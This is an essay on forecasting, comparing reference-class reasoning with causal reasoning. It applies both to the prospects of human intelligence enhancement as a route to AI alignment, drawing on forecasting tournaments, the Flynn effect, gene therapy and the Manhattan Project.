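In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, he and Hanson disagreed about whether aliens would be dangerous. Hanson thought the obvious comparison was with earlier meetings between strangers. Yudkowsky replied that one could instead note that no aliens seem to have consumed the stars, or that such meetings have become more peaceful as technology has advanced, and extrapolate to very peaceful aliens. He said Hanson argued this way about AI and asked why he didn't do the same about aliens. Yudkowsky suspected that people in such debates first decide what they believe, then look for a reference class that supports it and call the result the outside view.

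People can do this without noticing, because every case belongs to many classes. Suppose a laboratory is testing a new drug to improve memory. If 2 of the last 20 memory drugs worked, the chance of success looks like 10%. If 4 of the laboratory's own last 8 drugs worked, it looks like 50%. Both figures are correct, and choosing between them requires a causal judgement about whether the laboratory's skill or the difficulty of improving memory matters more. A commenter under *Outside view as the main debiasing technique* observes that a person needs an inside view to put something in a class at all.

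More data doesn't always settle the matter. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* discusses cases in which two statistical models pass all the same accuracy tests but give very different predictions. When every available class is poor, people often use the least bad one. *Multitudinous outside views* objects to this because naming a class doesn't make a prediction correct.

Supporters of enhancement might compare it to IVF, which most Americans opposed before it worked, while critics might compare it to brain training, which looked promising and then failed. Either side would be more convincing if it chose its reference class before checking how the cases turned out, and accepted what that class implied about other questions. Yudkowsky suggests listing the past events as bare facts, without labels such as "revolution" or "prophecy", and then asking how much we still seem to learn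 from them about the new case.

### Two attempts at repair

In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) proposed using several reference classes at once. A forecaster weights each class by how relevant it seems, combines the results, and then adjusts for anything important that the classes leave out. Suppose groups of teachers typically need three years to write a textbook and experienced authors need one and a half, while these teachers' own record suggests two. With weights of 50%, 20% and 30%, the forecast is 2.4 years. If one of the teachers then leaves, the forecaster adds a few months.

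Muehlhauser also wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose it. His method makes it harder for a forecaster to rely entirely on one convenient comparison. But it doesn't remove the bias, since a forecaster can still choose weights that give the answer they want, and using five reference classes instead of one helps little if they all share a flaw.

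He used computer processors to show that reasoning from mechanisms sometimes predicts better than extrapolating trends. The speed of a single processor had risen for decades through several changes of design, so the trend suggested further increases. The physics of heat and energy suggested that the rise would stop around 2005, and it stopped in 2004.

A reader asked whether anyone had predicted that progress would stall. A researcher found that the industry's forecasting reports had identified the obstacles early and accurately estimated when they might become critical. But the reports from 2001 to 2005 still projected speeds that proved far too high, although the industry described these as targets, and the researcher found nobody who had said that progress would definitely stall. The inside view had provided a good warning, but few people used it to make a forecast.

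Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, wanted to drop both terms. He had once urged people to take the outside view much more often, but came to think they applied the term to almost anything, including trends, expert surveys, gut feelings and the sense that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. In the rest, people relied on the good reputation of a method they were not using. He listed one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive among both the things people call outside views and the things they call inside views.

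He asked people to name the method instead. The arguments about enhancement and AI look quite different when sorted this way:

| Method | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Adding 40% to the cost of a railway | The new case may differ from the old ones |
| Analogy | Cyborg horses racing cars | There are few cases and the likeness is loose |
| Trend extrapolation | AI time horizons doubling every 3.6 months | The trend may bend or stop |
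| Deference | Using LEAP's median date for AGI | The experts may share a blind spot |
| Distrust of weird ideas | Rejecting superintelligence as science fiction | Some weird ideas are true |
| Causal model | Predicting 50 IQ points from a polygenic score | An untested step may fail |

By this standard, taw's argument combines an analogy with distrust of weird ideas, and Hanson's combines an analogy with a trend. Neither has statistical support comparable to Flyvbjerg's data on railways.

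One reviewer replied that people also misuse the word "truth", yet nobody stops using it. The reviewer found the distinction very helpful and would only ask people to be more precise about what they meant. Kokotajlo called this version sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept the old terms to mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Naming the method takes little effort and shows where each argument is weak, so it seems worth doing whether or not people keep the old terms.

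### Which kind of reasoning has forecast AI better?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on those dangers. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, who typically start from how often similar events have happened in the past. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for being persuasive.

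The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities each group gave to the AI progress that actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
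| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better every time, though they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. All four results depended on the rapid improvement of language models. If they are counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

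Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predict that nothing will change, or predict that current trends will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and roughly half of the experts dropped out. Their advantage on AI may have come more from following the field closely than from reasoning better.

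Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November.

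Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%, although the same forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, which Todd counts as correct. An older survey also did well for a while. In 2016, 352 AI experts predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and just after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions about right overall.

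Company leaders were the main group to expect too much. Todd suggests that anyone who heard them promise something in six months should have expected it in six to 18 months. This fits the planning fallacy, since they were forecasting their own projects. Superforecasters and academics, who were forecasting other people's projects, erred in the other direction, like Buehler's observers.

Trend extrapolation worked well, provided the forecaster chose the right trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster rate would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old rate and the new one, and so were too slow. Extending the new trend would have worked better, but choosing it over a longer history of slower progress required knowing what was driving the change. The forecasting record therefore counts most against assuming that AI would improve slowly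 because rapid improvement sounded far-fetched.

There is also evidence against excessive confidence in any method. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests in 2027, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

### From AI progress to enhancement and extinction

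The tournament's forecasters were too cautious about AI but too hopeful about climate technology, which is a reason to doubt that enhancement, like AI, will arrive sooner than people think. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as they did, and the median expert expected 60 times as much.

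Strong enhancement is more like those technologies than like software, because it depends on slow laboratory work and on regulators. Neither is a close match, since fertility clinics differ from hydrogen plants too. But a good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is no reason to trust someone's predicted date for the first engineered embryo.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to judge. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the resolved questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. History is of little help either, since humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody could have recorded it if it had.

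People may not have stable beliefs about such small chances. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A staff member expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested them. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would lower the superforecasters' estimate from 1% to 1 in 100,000.

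## What the historical comparisons suggest

Nobody has raised people's intelligence far above the normal range, so historical comparisons have to rely on cases that resemble parts of enhancement. Whole populations have gained IQ points as living conditions improved. Doctors have spent decades trying to change patients' genes. The Manhattan Project gathered some of the world's best scientists to build an atomic bomb. Supporters of strong enhancement prefer a much older case, the evolution of humans from apes.

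### A century of rising scores

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the 20th century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise is easy to miss because test-makers reset the average to 100 with each new test. Flynn calculates in *Beyond the Flynn Effect* that, by 1947 standards, American schoolchildren in 2002 had an average IQ of nearly 118.

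That is three times the gain that parents can expect from choosing the best of ten embryos. If the spread of scores stayed the same, about 75 times as many children in 2002 as in 1947 would have scored at least 160 by 1947 standards, but nobody noticed such an increase in prodigies. Flynn was puzzled by this too, and asked why people didn't have to make allowances for their parents' limitations. By today's standards, the average person in 1900 would have had an IQ between 50 and 70, and he thought it absurd to conclude that most people then were intellectually disabled.

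Flynn's explanation is that people improved at some kinds of thinking and hardly at all at others. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained 24 points on a test called Similarities, with questions such as how dawn and dusk are alike. They gained only four points on vocabulary and two on arithmetic. He thinks the spread of science taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases. He compares the uneven gains to the decathlon. Good athletes tend to do well in all ten events, but if everyone becomes obsessed with the 100 metres, sprint times can improve for decades without any improvement in the high jump.

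Newer evidence mostly fits this. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three versions of the same IQ test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose, but the gains on each part of the test were not proportional to how well that part reflects general ability.

A higher test score can therefore overstate the gain in general ability. This is a serious concern for any drug or training method that raises scores on a few tests. It matters less for genetic methods, because polygenic scores come from comparing people of the same generation, and those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Selecting embryos by these scores is therefore more likely to raise general ability than just the skills needed for a particular test.

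Flynn adds that IQ tests do not measure critical acumen or wisdom, and that "rising wisdom has not characterized our time". This is his opinion, since nobody measured wisdom in 1947. Still, an 18-point gain produced no obvious improvement in wisdom, which is discouraging for anyone who expects a slightly cleverer public to make better decisions about AI.

The rise has also stopped or reversed in several rich countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) used military test scores for Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explain that scores began to fall with men born after 1975, and that both the rise and the fall appear among brothers. Brothers have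 the same parents, so the cause can't be that less intelligent people were having more children, and something in the men's surroundings must have changed.

The Danish gains were largest among people with low scores, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*. If the same was true in the United States, the number of prodigies would have grown much less than 75-fold. A rising average would then be a poor guide to changes among the most able people, who matter most to the plan for solving alignment.

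### Iodine and lead

One of two well-understood causes of low scores is a lack of iodine in pregnancy, which harms the baby's brain. American companies began selling iodized salt in 1924, and economists later estimated that it raised IQ by about 15 points among the most deficient people. They inferred this from wartime records. The army sent recruits with higher test scores to the Air Forces, and men from deficient areas were more likely to go there if they were born after iodized salt arrived.

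Fifteen points is a far larger gain than any drug has produced in healthy adults, and the salt cost almost nothing. But deaths from thyroid disease rose for a time among older people in the deficient areas, whose bodies had adapted to having too little iodine. Extra iodine also does nothing for the intelligence of someone who already gets enough.

Lead harmed many more people. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that it lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 2.6 points on average, and by 5.9 points among those born between 1966 and 1970. These figures come from a model. They had blood tests from 11,616 young children, but none from before 1976, so they estimated earlier exposure from sales of leaded petrol. They took the effect of lead on IQ from an earlier international study.

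If the model is right, banning leaded petrol raised the average child's IQ about as much as choosing the best of ten embryos would, without requiring IVF. McFarland and colleagues estimate that leaded petrol cost Americans 824 million IQ points in total. If embryo selection gave 36,000 American children a year six extra points each, it would take about 3,800 years to add that many.

Removing lead should also increase the number of very intelligent people. If lead lowered the IQ of every American born in the late 1960s by 5.9 points, it cut the number scoring above 145 by about three quarters. McFarland and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 800 million children worldwide still have high levels of lead in their blood. Reducing lead exposure could make the population somewhat more intelligent without new science or a dispute about designer babies. But it only prevents harm, so it gives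 no reason to think that intelligence can be raised beyond the healthy range.

These two cases also show how much the speed of change can vary. Iodised salt spread within a few years because it cost shoppers little or nothing extra. Oil companies started selling leaded petrol in 1923 despite warnings from doctors. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Strong enhancement would be expensive and face determined opponents, so it is unlikely to spread as fast as iodised salt did.

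### Gene therapy's long delay

Gene therapy is a closer match for the laboratory work that strong enhancement requires. In 1990 American doctors treated Ashanti de Silva, a four-year-old whose immune system did not work because she lacked a working copy of one gene. They used a disabled virus to carry the gene into her blood cells. Boston Children's Hospital's *After decades of evolution, gene therapy arrives* describes what happened next. Her treatment encouraged many more trials, but in 1999 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in another trial when his immune system reacted to the virus used. In 2000 European doctors reported the first cures of a related immune disease. Within several years, five of the 20 children they had treated developed cancer because the virus had switched on a gene that causes leukaemia, and gene therapy "came to a halt".

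In 2017, American regulators approved Luxturna, a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness, 27 years after de Silva's treatment. That same year, the maker of Glybera, an earlier European product, chose not to renew its licence, according to Scientific American's *Gene Therapy Arrives*. The United States has now approved a dozen gene therapies for inherited diseases, including the first CRISPR medicine, according to BioPharma Dive, which also reports new cancer cases and several recent deaths in trials.

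In March 2023 a journal's database listed 3,900 trials of cell and gene therapies, and by September 2024 the Food and Drug Administration had approved 38 products, according to The Medicine Maker's *Fear Replaced by Understanding, Optimism, and Miracles*. The ratio of approvals to trials, about 1%, is not a success rate, because a single product may need several trials, nearly half of the trials took place outside the United States, and many were still running.

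The delay depends a great deal on where someone starts counting. Doctors first gave patients the CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2019, and regulators approved it in 2023. Suppose the first strongly enhanced children are born in 2035. If doctors then need four years to get the method right, the first reliably enhanced researchers will be about 20 in 2059. If doctors need 27 years, those researchers will reach that age in 2082. The CRISPR treatment moved quickly partly because its developers could learn from three decades of earlier failures. The first method of strong enhancement would be more like gene therapy in 1990.

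Supporters can fairly object that embryo methods avoid gene therapy's worst problem. Doctors had to get new DNA into a living patient's cells and could not take it out, whereas scientists can discard a stem cell if its edits go wrong. But gene therapists usually had to replace only one broken gene, and they could tell within months whether the patient was getting better. Scientists attempting strong enhancement would have to make hundreds of changes and wait ten years or more to see how well the child could think. Parents of a dying child will also accept risks that parents should not accept if they could have a healthy child without treatment.

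Gene therapy is also an overly optimistic comparison, since people remember it because it eventually worked. A fair comparison would include methods that never worked, such as the memory training that once seemed to raise intelligence.

### Brilliant people and the bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a government gathering exceptional people to solve a technical problem quickly. It began in 1942, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. Most were builders and factory workers, but a small group of physicists supplied the essential ideas. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a few hundred enhanced researchers could solve alignment during a halt.

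The physicists even faced a first critical try. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might set off nuclear reactions in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, expecting about six megatons. It produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of the crew died.

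Two calculations are too few to show how often such people make mistakes. But the physicists at Bikini were among the best in the world and had an excellent theory, and they still missed something that more than doubled the size of the explosion. Enhanced people would have to be much more reliable than those physicists to be trusted with the first critical try at alignment, and alignment researchers have no theory nearly as good.

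The Manhattan Project also shows how hard it is for scientists to control what they have made. Many joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had no serious bomb programme, but almost all his colleagues stayed, even after Germany surrendered. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms and a chance to surrender, but it never reached him.

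John von Neumann is an awkward example for supporters of enhancement, who often cite him to show how intelligent people can be. He helped design the atomic bomb and choose its targets. After the war, he wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. According to *Life* magazine, he said in 1950, "If you say today at five o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?"

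Von Neumann's conclusion followed from his premises. If a nuclear war is certain, it is better to fight it while the other side has few bombs. But the war was not certain, and more than 75 years later it has not happened. He had grown up in Hungary and hated Soviet communism, so he was not impartial. Intelligence seems to offer little protection against that sort of bias, and more of it might only have helped him argue for the attack more persuasively.

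It would be unfair to judge all very able people by von Neumann. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi opposed even developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Rotblat went on to share a Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament. The world may also have avoided nuclear war partly by luck, in which case von Neumann's fears were more reasonable than they now look. But the case shows that people this able can disagree completely about a question on which millions of lives depend. A government advised by fifty enhanced researchers might hear several confident and incompatible answers.

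The Manhattan Project is least like an alignment project in its purpose, since it set out to build a dangerous technology and an alignment project would try to make one safe. Biologists set a more hopeful precedent. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Researchers observed the pause, but it lasted less than a year for most of the work, while the enhancement plan needs a halt of decades.

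### From apes to humans

People who reason from mechanisms favour the precedent of human evolution. Six or seven million years ago, the ancestors of humans were apes with brains of perhaps 400 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's. A modern human brain is a little over three times as large and has much the same parts. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, and chimpanzees survive in the wild only where humans let them. They argue that if undirected evolution could achieve this, a further small change to the brain might also have enormous effects.

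This is good evidence that intelligence does not increase in proportion to brain size. It also undermines the idea that people are as intelligent as any creature could be, because evolution stopped at the present level for reasons such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a large brain needs, which have little to do with how well a mind could work.

But the change was not small by the standards of genetic engineering. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA. Most of these differences probably do nothing, and nobody knows how many helped to make people clever. Even so, making a few hundred edits to variants already common in the population is a different kind of change. Evolution also had several hundred thousand generations to remove the combinations that failed.

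The effects were slow to appear, too. People have looked much as they do now for about 300,000 years, and for about 96% of that time they lived by hunting and gathering. Farming, writing and science came long after the brain had reached its present size. Neanderthals died out even though their brains were as large as ours.

Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from what people learn from one another. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha and ate the same local plant, nardoo, but they lacked the knowledge, built up over many generations, of how to prepare it safely.

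Enhanced people would at least inherit everything humanity has already learned, so they would not need 300,000 years to make a difference. But the jump from apes to humans may have depended on language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. People can cross that threshold only once, so another 50 IQ points would bring no comparable gain unless enhanced people found a new way of thinking or sharing knowledge.

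The precedent is more useful for showing that much greater intelligence is possible than for predicting what a moderate increase would do. It also gives little reason for optimism about AI, since the apes did not benefit when a more intelligent species appeared.

### Why clever people have not made themselves cleverer

The economist Bryan Caplan draws the opposite lesson, writing on Econlib (2013) that smarter creatures show no tendency to increase their own intelligence. People with high IQs don't get smarter as adults, even if they spend their careers studying intelligence. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asks. He adds that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so each improvement would be smaller than the last.

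Caplan was arguing against superintelligent machines, but his first point applies even better to people. The experts he mentions have had a strong motive and as much knowledge as anyone. Their failure is consistent with the trials on adults, in which drugs and training did very little.

Readers replied to Caplan in two ways. Some said that people do make themselves smarter, by learning how to study or by using pencils and computers. Others said that people have never had the tools to change their own brains, whereas programmers can rewrite software. One reader noticed that these replies conflict, since people can't both succeed at making themselves smarter and lack the means to try.

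The reply about tools is the better one. In 1900 nobody who studied powered flight had managed to fly an aeroplane. That was a good reason to distrust the machines of the day, but it didn't show that aeroplanes were impossible, because engineers still lacked a light enough engine. Similarly, Caplan's observation counts heavily against the idea that anyone can become much smarter with what is available now. It counts for little against methods that nobody has tried, because experts would have failed to raise their own IQs whether or not such methods could work. Even a perfect germline method would do nothing for the experts, who are already adults. As an argument about machines, Caplan's observation is much weaker now that AI does part of the work of improving AI.

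Caplan's point about levelling off also favours human enhancement in one respect. Econlib's readers objected that a process can level off far above anything people know, which is a real worry about AI. But each round of germline enhancement would take a generation, so even if enhanced people were better at enhancing their children, society would have decades to see what was happening.

Caplan ends by saying, "I'll believe it when I see it." One reader asked whether he would have said the same about the first atomic bomb, or would have fled Hiroshima. Waiting for proof is a poor response to a danger that may come without warning. It makes more sense for a proposed remedy, though a remedy that takes 30 years has to start long before anyone can see it work.

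### Putting the two views together

Suppose someone thinks through each step of a germline method and concludes that it has a 60% chance of raising IQ by at least 30 points by 2060. They also look at past medical projects and find that only 10% worked. Both figures are illustrative, though about 10% of drugs that enter human trials are eventually approved.

One way to combine the figures is to average their log-odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 60% becomes 1.5 and 10% becomes one ninth. The natural logarithms of these odds are 0.41 and −2.20. Their average is −0.90, which converts back to a probability of 29%. Someone who trusts the record more could give it three times the weight:

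(0.41 + 3 × (−2.20)) / 4 = −1.55

This gives 18%. But suppose someone else thinks the right comparison is with reproductive techniques that had already worked in mice, and that 40% of those went on to work in people.

| Track record | Equal weights | Record gets three times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 18% |
| 40% | 50% | 45% |

Changing the reference class moves the answer by 21 to 27 percentage points, compared with 5 to 11 for changing the weights. Arguments about how far to trust the outside view in general are therefore often about the less important choice.

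Averaging also has a flaw, because the 10% success rate already reflects plausible mechanisms. Every drug that reaches human trials has one, or nobody would have paid for the trial. A plausible mechanism should therefore raise the estimate only if it is better than most. An alternative is to start from 10% and estimate how much more often such strong arguments accompany methods that work than methods that don't. If the answer is three times as often, the odds rise from one ninth to one third, and the chance is 25%. If it is ten times, the chance is 53%. The sibling data on embryo selection justify a large multiple like this, but the untested prediction of 50 points does not.

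### Different questions need different evidence

Whether enhancement would "work" depends on how long the biology takes, how much ability rises and what the enhanced people then do, so no single number can describe it. If the biology has a 29% chance of succeeding in time, and the enhanced people would then have a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the plan has about a 6% chance of success.

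The record of past projects is most useful for predicting how long the biology will take. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky compares a good outside view to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Medical research comes fairly close to this because, whatever the method, researchers have to raise money, satisfy regulators, find out why the first patients reacted badly and try again. A scientist who understands a technique perfectly may still leave these delays out of the forecast. Anyone who predicts a strong method within eight years should explain why it would avoid these delays.

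Mechanisms are a better guide than history to the size of the gain. The history of gene therapy adds nothing to geneticists' calculations for gains within the normal range. Those calculations are much less reliable for larger gains, but there is no close historical match to use instead. The rise in test scores is still a useful caution, because it shows that a large gain in IQ may come with a much smaller gain in what people can do.

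We can't learn much from either approach about what far more intelligent people would do. Nobody has observed such people, and any theory of their behavior would have to come from less intelligent people. Research on expertise helps a little. Sotala explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that practice makes people better only if they find out when they are wrong. He cites a 1992 review in which chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters performed well, while court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas a judge who releases a prisoner on bail has to wait much longer and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

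Alignment research and AI policy are more like the judge's work. Extra intelligence might help people learn from fewer examples, but they would still need some. Sotala describes a fire-fighter who ordered his crew out of a burning house without knowing why, moments before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about. The room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire, and he had seen enough of those to sense that something was wrong. Alignment researchers can practise on weaker AI systems, but they can't practise for the first critical try.

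Some things are also hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a forecaster whose first measurements are a thousand times more accurate can predict only about ten days further ahead. If the effects of a new AI law or treaty behave like this, enhanced advisers might foresee them only slightly better than today's advisers. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that humans may be nowhere near them. He was writing about AI, which can take in far more information than a person, so his reply offers less reassurance about how well enhanced humans could predict.
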